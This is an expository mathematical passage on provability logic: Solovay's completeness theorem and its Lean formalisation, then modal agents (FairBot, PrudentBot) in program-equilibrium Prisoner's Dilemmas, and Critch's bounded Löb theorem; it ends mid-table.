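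Saitou and Noguchi checked the fixed-point theorem, including uniqueness, in Lean. They derive it from Craig interpolation. Let E(p) be the assumption that p ↔ A(p) holds and is provable. Solutions are unique, so E(p) and E(q) together imply p ↔ q, and therefore E(p) ∧ p implies E(q) → q. The left side doesn't mention q and the right side doesn't mention p, so an interpolant D contains neither letter. Then E(p) implies p ↔ D, so D is the solution.

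Lean can compute D from a cut-free proof of the implication, but a user has to enter that proof by hand. If the user knows only from Kripke models that the implication holds, Lean has no proof to compute D from. Gignoux had also checked a special case in Lean, for formulas that begin with □ or ◇, as a lemma for a different proof of Craig interpolation. That version proves that the interpolants exist, but Lean cannot compute them.

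## Does provability logic miss any law of provability that arithmetic can prove?

GL misses no law of provability that PA can prove. If PA proves every arithmetical translation of a modal formula, then GL proves the formula. Solovay published this result in 1976. His proof turns a finite countermodel into sentences of arithmetic, using a function that moves between the countermodel's worlds as it goes through the proofs of PA. Saitou and Noguchi have checked the theorem in Lean and know of no earlier machine-checked work on the arithmetical side of provability logic.

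### From modal formulas to arithmetic

A realization f assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each propositional letter. Three rules extend it to all modal formulas:

- f(⊥) is ⊥,
- f(A → B) is f(A) → f(B),
- f(□A) is the provability predicate applied to the code of f(A).

For example, if f(p) is Goldbach's conjecture, then f(□p → p) is the sentence "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true".

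Solovay's result has two halves.

- Soundness: if GL proves A, then PA proves f(A) for every realization f.
- Completeness: if GL does not prove A, then there is a realization f such that PA does not prove f(A).

Soundness follows from D1, D2 and the internal Löb's theorem, and Pakhomov (2017), in *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points*, credits it essentially to Löb. Completeness is much harder to prove. It means that if GL does not prove a formula, PA fails to prove at least one of its translations. PA may still prove others. For example, GL does not prove □p → p, but PA proves f(□p → p) when f(p) is 0 = 0. A formula without letters has only one translation, so PA proves that translation exactly when GL proves the formula. The outcome of a game between two modal agents is expressed by a formula without letters. Soundness is enough to show that PA proves they cooperate, but completeness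 is needed to show that PA has no such proof.

### Solovay's construction

Suppose GL does not prove A. By the modal completeness theorem, A is false at some world of a finite model. We keep only this world and the worlds it points to, and number them from 1 to n, starting with this world. Then we add a world 0 that points to all the others and where the same letters are true as at world 1.

The next step is to define a function h from numbers to worlds, together with sentences λ₀, …, λₙ, where λᵢ means "h eventually stays at world i":

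- h(0) = 0.
- If m codes a proof in PA of ¬λⱼ, and h(m) points to j, then h(m + 1) = j.
- Otherwise h(m + 1) = h(m).

So h moves to a world only when there is a proof that it will not stay there. This definition follows Henk's *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL*. It is circular, because h depends on the sentences and the sentences are about h. A generalized diagonal lemma handles the circularity by providing several sentences that refer to one another. The construction is the same as for a single sentence, except that each formula receives the codes of all the formulas, not just its own.

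In fact, h never leaves world 0. It moves only along arrows, and the model is finite and has no loops, so h must stop somewhere. Suppose it stops at a world i other than 0, so that λᵢ is true. But h moved to i because PA proves ¬λᵢ, and PA's theorems are true, so λᵢ is false. This contradiction shows that λ₀ is true, although PA cannot prove it.

PA does prove the following facts.

1. Exactly one of λ₀, …, λₙ is true.
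2. If i points to j, then λᵢ → ¬□¬λⱼ.
3. If i is not 0, then λᵢ → □¬λᵢ.
4. If i is not 0, then λᵢ → □D, where D is the disjunction of the sentences λⱼ for all worlds j that i points to.

Fact 1 holds because h must stop. For fact 2, suppose h stays at i although PA proves ¬λⱼ. We can always add redundant lines to a proof, so ¬λⱼ has proofs with arbitrarily large codes. One of them comes after h has reached i, and h then moves to j, which contradicts the assumption that it stays at i. Fact 3 holds because h can reach i only through a proof of ¬λᵢ.

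Fact 4 needs formalized Σ₁-completeness, the stronger fact behind D3. If h reaches i, a mechanical check can confirm it, so PA proves that h reaches i. From there, h can only stay at i or move to worlds that i points to, and Fact 3 rules out staying.

Now let f(p) be the disjunction of the sentences λᵢ for all worlds i where p is true, or ⊥ if there are none. For every world i from 1 to n and every subformula B of A,

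- if B is true at i, then PA proves λᵢ → f(B),
- if B is false at i, then PA proves λᵢ → ¬f(B).

The proof is by induction on how B is built. The case for letters follows from the definition of f and fact 1, and the propositional connectives are routine. There are two cases for □B.

Suppose □B is true at i. Then B is true at every world j that i points to, so PA proves λⱼ → f(B) for each of them, and therefore D → f(B). By D1 and D2, PA proves □D → □f(B), and fact 4 gives λᵢ → □f(B).

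Suppose □B is false at i. Then i points to a world j where B is false. PA proves λⱼ → ¬f(B), and hence f(B) → ¬λⱼ. By D1 and D2, it proves □f(B) → □¬λⱼ, and fact 2 gives λᵢ → ¬□f(B).

Since A is false at world 1, PA proves λ₁ → ¬f(A). If PA also proved f(A), it would prove ¬λ₁, and by D1 also □¬λ₁. World 0 points to world 1, so by fact 2 PA would then prove ¬λ₀. But λ₀ is true and PA proves nothing false, so PA does not prove f(A).

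### The construction for □p → p

The formula □p → p fails in a model with a single world, numbered 1, where p is false. The world has no outgoing arrows, so □p is true there. After we add world 0, the model is

0 → 1.

The function h starts at 0 and moves to 1 if some number codes a proof of ¬λ₁. It cannot move again, so PA proves λ₁ ↔ □¬λ₁. This makes λ₁ Jeroslow's sentence "I am refutable", which is equivalent to □⊥ by the fixed-point theorem for GL. So λ₀ is equivalent to Con(PA), and h leaves world 0 only if PA is inconsistent. Fact 2 becomes Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA), which is the second incompleteness theorem proved inside PA.

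Since p is true at neither world, f(p) is ⊥. The translation of □p → p is therefore □⊥ → ⊥, that is, Con(PA), which PA does not prove.

### The theorem in Lean

Saitou and Noguchi's theorem covers every theory T that includes IΣ₁ and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. The box stands for provability in T, expressed by the concrete predicate they had already built for the incompleteness theorems. The result depends on the height of T, which is the smallest n such that T proves □ⁿ⊥ (⊥ preceded by n boxes), or infinity if there is no such n. They do not assume that T's theorems are true.

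**Arithmetical completeness.** If T has infinite height, then T proves every translation of A exactly when GL proves A. If T has height n, the same holds with GL + □ⁿ⊥ in place of GL.

PA has infinite height because every □ⁿ⊥ is false. More generally, the height is infinite whenever T is Σ₁-sound, meaning that every Σ₁ sentence T proves is true.

The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) shows why the theorem needs a condition of this kind. It is consistent because PA does not prove Con(PA), but it proves its own inconsistency, so its height is 1. It therefore proves □φ for every sentence φ. This makes □⊥ one of its laws of provability, although GL does not prove □⊥.

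The Lean proof also embeds a finite countermodel in arithmetic. The construction starts from a world that points to all the others, so Saitou and Noguchi needed a stronger modal completeness theorem than the one checked in HOL Light. They proved completeness for models with such a world and for tree-shaped models. The self-reference comes from the Solovay sentences, which refer to one another and therefore require the simultaneous form of the diagonal lemma. Saitou and Noguchi's abstract layer states the lemma for only one sentence at a time.

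The first Lean proof of the completeness theorem without `sorry`, the placeholder for a gap in a proof, dates from 6 April 2025, seven months after the formalization of the second incompleteness theorem. Up to that point, none of the code for these theorems was generated by AI. The provability logic code now has its own package, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*, which was at version 0.1.0 in July 2026.

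Saitou and Noguchi also checked what happens when the letters may stand only for sentences built from □⊥ with □ and the propositional connectives. PA then proves a further law,

□((A ∧ □A) → B) ∨ □((B ∧ □B) → A),

and adding it to GL gives exactly the laws PA proves for such sentences. It adds nothing for formulas without letters. Another of their theorems covers the reading of □ as "provable and true", for which Grzegorczyk's logic is complete.

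### The logic S of true statements about provability

Every translation of □p → p is true, although PA does not prove all of them. Solovay's second theorem states that the formulas whose translations are all true are the theorems of the logic S, which consists of GL with the axiom □A → A for every A. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) calls this logic GLS.

S keeps modus ponens but not the box rule. The rule would lead from □⊥ → ⊥ to □(□⊥ → ⊥), which means that PA proves its own consistency, and that is false. S proves □(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p), which fails in a three-world model of GL, because the formula is an instance of the new axiom.

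A program can also decide S, because S reduces to GL. S proves A exactly when GL proves that A follows from the formulas □B → B for all subformulas □B of A. For example, ¬□¬□⊥ means that PA does not prove its own consistency. Its subformula □⊥ gives the assumption □⊥ → ⊥. GL proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥, and these two implications together give ¬□¬□⊥.

The reduction also gives a way to find a false translation of A if S does not prove A. There is then a finite model where A is false at world 1 but all the formulas □B → B are true there. We again add world 0, and the induction from Solovay's construction also works for world 0. The new case is when □B is true at world 1. B is then true at world 1 and at the worlds it points to, and world 0 agrees with world 1. Each of the sentences λ₀, …, λₙ therefore implies f(B), so PA proves f(B) and, by D1, PA also proves □f(B). The induction shows that PA proves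 λ₀ → ¬f(A). Since λ₀ is true, f(A) is false.

The Lean version of this theorem again covers all suitable theories T, but here T's theorems must all be true.

### Laws of provability in other theories

GL and S are both about provability in PA. GL contains the formulas whose translations are all provable in PA, while S contains those whose translations are all true. More generally, we can let □ stand for provability in a theory T and ask which formulas have translations that are all provable in another theory U.

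When T is PA and U is PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom Con(PA), U proves f(A) exactly when PA proves f(¬□⊥ → A). By Solovay's theorem, the resulting logic consists of the formulas A for which GL proves ¬□⊥ → A. This logic doesn't contain □□⊥ → □⊥, so PA+1 cannot prove this instance of reflection for PA.

Lev Beklemishev completed the classification of all these logics, after work by Sergei Artemov, Albert Visser and Giorgi Japaridze. It sorts them into four families, mainly by the heights of the finite models in which their formulas fail, where the height of a model is the length of its longest chain of arrows. Saitou and Noguchi checked the classification in Lean. The case where U consists of all true sentences of arithmetic is the easiest to describe:

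| Theory T | Axioms to add to GL for the true laws of provability in T |
|---|---|
| all theorems true | □A → A (the logic S) |
| Σ₁-sound, but some theorem false | ¬□⊥ and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B) (the logic D) |
| not Σ₁-sound, infinite height | ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n |
| height n | □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ |

The second axiom of D is true for Σ₁-sound theories because □A ∨ □B is equivalent to a Σ₁ sentence. If T proves that sentence, then it is true, so T proves A or T proves B. For PA + ¬Con(PA), which has height 1, the last row gives □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥, which is correct because the theory is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

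The hardest part of the general classification is ruling out logics strictly between two rows of this table. For logics with formulas that fail at every height, Lean has checked that none lies between the third row and D, or between D and S.

For this part of the project, Saitou and Noguchi wrote the formal statements and the overall strategy. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the proofs, with directions from them such as which induction to use. The classification and a reorganisation of the code took about three weeks. Lean checks such proofs the same way as any others.

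### Results that still have gaps

Two related results still contain a `sorry`, although the classification does not depend on either.

One of them states that D is the logic of an actual pair of theories, where T is any Σ₁-sound theory and U is T plus □φ → φ for every Σ₁ sentence φ. The missing step is a theorem about which extensions of T can prove such reflection principles. Its proof needs partial truth predicates, which the Lean project does not yet have. By Tarski's theorem, no formula defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but a partial truth predicate defines it for sentences that alternate between "there is" and "for all" at most a fixed number of times.

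The other result is uniform completeness. In Solovay's construction, the realization f depends on the formula A. The uniform theorem gives a single f such that, for every A, T proves f(A) exactly when GL proves A. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* relies on this version for some of its completeness proofs.

### Would another proof be easier to check?

Henk views the construction model-theoretically, using a very large Kripke model whose worlds are models of PA. A model M points to a model N if N is definable inside M, together with a truth predicate for N that has certain provable properties. Then □φ is true in M exactly when φ is true in every model M points to. The main tool is the formalized completeness theorem. If □φ is false in M, then the statement that PA + ¬φ is consistent is true in M, and the theorem constructs a model of PA + ¬φ inside M.

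A model of PA in which λᵢ is true then corresponds to world i of the finite countermodel, and a modal formula is true at world i exactly when its translation is true in the model. PA does not refute λ₁, so it has a model where λ₁ is true. Since A is false at world 1, f(A) is false in that model, so PA cannot prove f(A). This argument makes the conclusion easier to see than Solovay's proof does, but Henk calls it a new perspective rather than a new proof and considers Solovay's proof technically simpler. It would be harder to machine-check as well, because it uses the same sentences λᵢ and also needs the formalized completeness theorem, which the Lean project lacks.

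Pakhomov's proof differs more from Solovay's, because Pakhomov writes the sentences down explicitly instead of constructing them with the diagonal lemma. When Joseph Shipman asked on a mailing list in 2009 for important theorems with essentially only one proof, Sambin suggested Solovay's theorem. Dick de Jongh, Marc Jumelet and Franco Montagna had already found a proof without the function h, but it still used the diagonal lemma.

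His example is the formula ◇p → (◇q → ◇(p ∧ q)), which means that if p and q are each consistent with PA, then so is their conjunction. It fails at a world that points to two others, one where only p is true and one where only q is. In Solovay's construction, the order of the proofs determines which of the two upper worlds h reaches. Pakhomov instead uses the size of a supposed proof of 0 = 1. Consider the sequence

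0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65536, …,

where each term after the first is 2 to the power of the previous one. Let log*(x) be the position of the last term that is at most x, counting from 0. For example, log*(100) = 4 and log*(100,000) = 5. The realization is

- f(p): PA proves 0 = 1, and log* of the smallest code of such a proof is even,
- f(q): PA proves 0 = 1, and log* of the smallest code of such a proof is odd.

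Both sentences are false, and PA refutes their conjunction, but each is consistent with PA. Pakhomov proves the consistency using nonstandard models, which contain elements larger than every numeral. Given such an element u, one can construct another model that agrees with the first up to u and has a proof of 0 = 1 whose code is greater than u but less than 2 to the power 2ᵘ. A suitable choice of u places the smallest code of such a proof between two neighbouring terms of the sequence, which makes its log* even or odd as required. The translation of the formula is therefore false, and PA does not prove it.

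This proof would probably be much harder to check than Solovay's. PA must prove a counterpart of fact 2, so the argument about nonstandard models has to work inside arithmetic. Pakhomov carries it out in ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. The Lean project has no arguments of this kind about nonstandard models. Pakhomov also needs bounds on the lengths of proofs, so his result depends on details of the coding that don't matter in Solovay's proof. The proof still uses self-reference indirectly, because it relies on the second incompleteness theorem and on results about proof length that use the diagonal lemma. Pakhomov is unsure whether his method works for theories weaker than PA, whereas the Lean theorem covers IΣ₁.

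In *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026) keep the self-referential sentences but replace the countermodel with a finite tree of sequents. This avoids modal completeness, which Maggesi and Perini Brogi had described as an unavoidable step in proofs of this kind. Becker and Sierra Miranda treat the search for a cut-free proof as a finite game between a verifier and a refuter. If GL does not prove A, the refuter has a winning strategy, which gives the tree. The sentences λᵢ describe where a function stops in this tree, and f makes the formulas on the left of each sequent true and those on the right false.

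For GL, a machine-checked proof using this method would avoid only the modal completeness theorem, which has already been proved in HOL Light and Lean. The method is more useful for logics such as ER. ER describes two provability predicates at once, and no class of Kripke models without extra structure characterises it. Becker and Sierra Miranda prove ER's arithmetical completeness with only minor changes to their proof for GL.

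## Why do programs that search for proofs about each other cooperate?

Suppose that each of two programs cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other one does. A proof that both cooperate would then make both cooperate, so PA proves □φ → φ, where φ is the sentence "both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first gave this kind of argument, in an unpublished draft. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed it into a general method for working out how such programs play each other. Showing that programs cooperate takes few assumptions, but showing that a program defects takes more, usually that PA or a stronger theory is consistent.

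### A game between programs

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating, so if the two play once and choose independently, both defect and get 1 each.

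In the version for programs, each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and then makes a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

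This equilibrium is fragile because adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, as Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. CliqueBot could include a list of acceptable programs, but its programmer would have to think of them all in advance. It could also run its opponent to see what the opponent does, but two programs that ran each other would never finish.

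### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it (it is "unexploitable"), because it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent does too, and PA's theorems are true. An opponent of FairBot can therefore never get 4, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, so if two FairBots cooperate, they are in equilibrium.

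It is not obvious that they do cooperate. If both defected, there would be no proof that either cooperates, and both searches would fail, which also looks consistent. Löb's theorem rules this out. Take two FairBots with different source code, and let A and B be the sentences that the first and the second cooperate. By the programs' definitions, PA proves

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

Gross and colleagues' Agda proof derives A and B one at a time. Barasz and colleagues apply Löb's theorem only once, to A ∧ B:

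1. A ∧ B implies A and implies B, so by D1 and D2 PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
2. By the definitions, □A implies B and □B implies A.
3. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

If the two programs are identical, A and B are the same sentence and A ↔ □A is Henkin's sentence.

The FairBots don't have to use the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one that searches for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA) and another that searches in PA+1, two theories that contradict each other. Both theories include PA, and PA can verify this. A proof of A ∧ B in PA would therefore make both programs cooperate, and the argument works as before.

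However, a FairBot that uses a false theory can be exploited. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction always defects, but PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it cooperates. A FairBot using this theory therefore cooperates with it and gets 0.

### Modal agents

Let X(Y) be the sentence "X cooperates with Y". FairBot's rule is then

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

DefectBot, which always defects, has the rule ⊥, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates, has the rule ⊤. These are all modal agents. In general, X is a modal agent if PA proves, for every opponent Z,

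X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)),

where φ is a formula of provability logic with every letter inside a box, and Y₁, …, Yₙ are simpler modal agents. An agent of rank 0 considers only how its opponent plays against it. An agent of rank 1 can also consider how the opponent plays against agents of rank 0, and so on. The ranks prevent circular definitions.

When two modal agents play each other, substituting one agent's formula into the other's gives a self-referential equation. By the fixed-point theorem for GL, this equation has a solution without sentence letters, and all its solutions are equivalent. The outcome therefore depends only on the two formulas, not on how the programs are written. A modal agent also makes the same move against any two opponents that provably always act alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a rewritten version of itself even when PA proves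 that the two versions make the same moves.

### Computing outcomes on a chain of worlds

We can use a Kripke model to find the outcome of a match. Its worlds are 0, 1, 2, and so on, and each world points to all lower ones. □A is true at a world if A is true at every lower world, so all boxes are true at world 0. Since every letter in an agent's rule is inside a box, the agent's move at one world depends only on moves at lower worlds, and we can work out the moves from world 0 upwards.

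Two FairBots cooperate at world 0 because all boxes are true there. At every later world, they cooperate because both cooperated at all earlier worlds. Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at world 0, for the same reason, but DefectBot defects there, so FairBot defects from world 1 on.

| Match | Player | Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot v FairBot | each | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
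| FairBot v DefectBot | FairBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| | DefectBot | ⊥ | D | D | D | D |

An agent's actual move is the one it makes at all sufficiently high worlds. At world 0, PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. More generally, □ⁿ⊥ is true only at worlds below n. All these sentences are false of the natural numbers, so low worlds do not describe what actually happens.

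The chain also shows which theory can prove each outcome. If an agent makes the same move at every world, PA proves that it makes that move. PA+1 adds the axiom ¬□⊥, which excludes world 0, and PA+2 also excludes world 1. PA therefore proves that two FairBots cooperate, but proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires PA+1.

The truth value of every formula without sentence letters is constant from some world on, so each match between modal agents has a definite outcome. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes these outcomes, and they and their coauthors used it to check the results in their paper.

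### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would give it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, and attribute the feeling that CooperateBot deserves better to our tendency to anthropomorphise it. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could make its host much sicker but doesn't, and nobody would reward such a virus by deliberately infecting their friends.

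PrudentBot avoids the mistake. It cooperates with X if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

As a modal formula, with PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the rule is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot meets it because it defects against DefectBot from world 1 on. Once that condition holds, PrudentBot's rule reduces to FairBot's, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot from world 1 on, so it cooperates with itself.

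If the second search used PA instead of PA+1, FairBot would fail the test. The statement that FairBot defects against DefectBot is equivalent to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. The last two rows of this table show what happens to such a variant:

| Match | Player | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot v FairBot | each | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot v PrudentBot | each | C | C | C | C |
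| PrudentBot v DefectBot | PrudentBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot v CooperateBot | PrudentBot | C | C | D | D |
| PA-only variant v FairBot | variant | C | D | D | D |
| | FairBot | C | C | D | D |

The variant also defects against itself.

An even stronger theory in the second condition would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without risking exploitation, since the first condition would stay the same. An example comes from *Is there only one FairBot?*, an online discussion about whether FairBot is the only unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself. A commenter who had worked on the question with Claude answered that it is, if the agent's rule has no boxes inside boxes. With nested boxes there are others, such as the agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot this agent cooperates at worlds 0 and 1, so PA+1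 cannot prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against it, but would cooperate if the second condition used PA+2.

### What each result assumes

The proof that two FairBots cooperate is a derivation in GL from their two rules, which the soundness half of Solovay's result turns into a proof in PA. A FairBot cooperates whenever this proof exists, whether or not the system's other theorems are true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) therefore doesn't need its assumption that the formal system's theorems are true to get from the proof of cooperation to actual cooperation. PA doesn't even have to be consistent, because if it were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone.

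Other results need more, in addition to a derivation in GL:

| Claim | Further assumption |
|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot and PrudentBot | none |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | PA is consistent |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | PA+1 is consistent |
| FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable | PA proves nothing false about their opponents' moves |

The consistency assumption is easy to overlook. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author admits being surprised that the assumption was needed to show that a version of FairBot defects against DefectBot.

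Showing that PA has no proof of some outcome takes the completeness half, but not Solovay's construction, because the formula for an outcome has no letters. Suppose such a formula A is false at world n. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ is false only at world n, so GL proves

A → (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥).

If PA proved A, it would prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, and by Löb's theorem also □ⁿ⊥. That sentence is false, and PA proves nothing false.

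### What modal agents cannot do

Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent of rank 0, meaning one that considers no third party, can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. PrudentBot does both, so its test has to involve some third party, and it uses DefectBot. One commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* calls that choice "a little hacked", since the relevant question is whether the opponent would defect against PrudentBot if PrudentBot defected.

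Suppose X has rank 0, so that its move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's move against it. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. In that case, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X therefore makes the same move against both opponents, so it cooperates with CooperateBot too.

*Yet more modal combat* proposes an agent that uses a weak and a strong theory, such as PA and PA+1, instead of the test. It cooperates if the strong theory proves that its opponent cooperates with it and the weak theory does not. Otherwise it defects. On the chain, this agent cooperates with itself from world 1 on, and it defects against CooperateBot. But it has rank 0, so the theorem applies, and it and FairBot defect against each other.

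No modal agent does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward any behaviour. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but not with FairBot or PrudentBot. More generally, Barasz and colleagues note that if two modal agents ever act differently against the same modal agent, some other modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They still hoped for a weaker standard of optimality, since nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice. A later comment on Arbital's *Modal combat* concludes that there is probably no deeply useful standard of this kind.

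Mutual cooperation can fail because an opponent waits too long to cooperate. WaitFairBot, which has a parameter K, defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K. At a higher world it cooperates with X if X has cooperated with it at every lower world from K on. Any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues only sketch a proof, but a short one follows from the chain of worlds. X's move at world K depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot acts exactly like DefectBot. X therefore plays at world K as it would against DefectBot, which for large K means it defects. WaitFairBot then never cooperates with X.

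An agent that no modal agent can exploit may still be exploitable by other programs. JustBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents it always acts like FairBot, so none of them can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot, which it recognises by its source code, would exploit JustBot.

### Unlimited searches and unreadable opponents

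No program can implement FairBot as defined so far, because no program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. The usual fix is to limit the length of the proofs FairBot looks for, and Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is large enough.

FairBot's choice also depends on its opponent's source code more than the comparison with CliqueBot suggests. For example, FairBot defects against an opponent that cooperates unless PA proves a contradiction. This opponent always cooperates, like CooperateBot, but PA cannot prove that it does. A FairBot that used PA+1 would cooperate with this opponent, but it would defect against one that cooperates unless PA+1 proves a contradiction. FairBot's choice depends on whether its theory can prove that the opponent cooperates, and this depends on how the opponent reaches its decision.

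Within this limit, proof-based programs can also cooperate with programs that work quite differently. Oesterheld considers a FairBot that runs its opponent's program and copies the resulting move instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the opponent, which prevents two such programs from running each other forever. Let B be the sentence that this program cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. If PA proves B, the proof-based FairBot cooperates, and the other program copies it. So PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

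PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with this program, because the program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Its second condition must require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is at most 1 − ε. With this change, Oesterheld shows that any two of these programs cooperate and form an equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3. If ε were larger, a player could do better against the program that copies moves by always defecting, for an average payoff of 4ε + (1 − ε).

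Barasz and colleagues concede that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, relax this assumption by giving each program only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. They prove that if each player can always replace a program with one that makes any desired move and looks the same to the opponent, equilibria without randomisation have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. In their experiments with eight programs, cooperation increased as the programs received more information, except in a few narrow ranges where they had little information.

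### Why cooperation rather than defection?

Two DefectBots are in equilibrium even when each program can read the other's source code, because neither player can gain by switching programs. Löb's theorem explains why two FairBots cooperate, but it doesn't explain why a player should submit FairBot.

Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. For two CupodBots, let A be the sentence that the first defects and B the sentence that the second defects. PA again proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, so by the same argument both defect. Löb's theorem leads to whichever move the programs make when they find a proof. When FairBot plays CupodBot, FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects at world 0, but both do the opposite from world 1 on. So FairBot defects and gets 4, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues solved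 an open problem by proving that this outcome is the same when both programs have the same limit on proof length.

One argument for the cooperative equilibria is that they are more stable. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that FairBot and PrudentBot form a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can all gain by switching together. Two DefectBots do not, because both would gain by switching to FairBot.

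Duclaux and colleagues instead simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. They used eight programs, including a FairBot with limited search, and gave each full access to its opponent's source code. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, usually with a mixture of FairBot, CooperateBot and a program called TitForTatBot. When they used ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. This supports the idea that cooperation can spread without anyone planning it, but the result depends on which programs are available at the start.

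Other games are harder because they may have several outcomes that both players prefer to the ordinary equilibrium. Two programs like FairBot can secure one of these outcomes if both look for proofs of it. If each player prefers a different outcome, they still have to agree on which one to try to prove, and Barasz and colleagues left how to do this as an open problem.

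## Does cooperation survive when the proof search is limited?

Two FairBots still cooperate when each searches only proofs of up to k characters, if k is large enough. Andrew Critch proved this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which appeared online in 2016 and in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. His proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but also tracks the lengths of the proofs involved. A later result, Payor's lemma, gives a shorter proof of cooperation for agents with a slightly different rule.

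### Why Löb's theorem does not settle the question

Let FairBotₖ be a program that searches all strings of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Unlike the unlimited FairBot, it always halts. Let □ₙφ mean that φ has a proof of at most n characters. If A is the sentence that FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself, then PA proves A ↔ □ₖA. Löb's theorem applies only if PA proves □A → A, which doesn't follow from this, because every proof of A might be longer than k characters.

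We can't replace □ with □ₖ in Löb's theorem either. For any fixed k, PA proves □ₖφ → φ for every φ, because there are only finitely many strings of up to k characters, and PA proves of each one whether it is a proof of φ. If one of them is, PA proves φ. Otherwise, PA proves ¬□ₖφ. Löb's theorem for □ₖ would therefore make every sentence provable, including ⊥.

This check needs a different proof for each k, whereas Critch's theorem assumes a single proof that covers all k. PA has no such proof of □ₖ⊥ → ⊥, because proving it for all k would amount to proving Con(PA).

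### What each derivability condition costs

In standard PA the numeral for k has more than k characters, so FairBotₖ could not even read a proof that mentions k. Critch therefore uses a version of PA with binary numerals, which need only about lg k characters, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. His version also has abbreviations, so that a proof has to write out a long formula only once. In this system the derivability conditions take the following form:

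| | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | if PA proves φ, it proves □φ | if PA proves φ in n characters, it proves □ₙφ |
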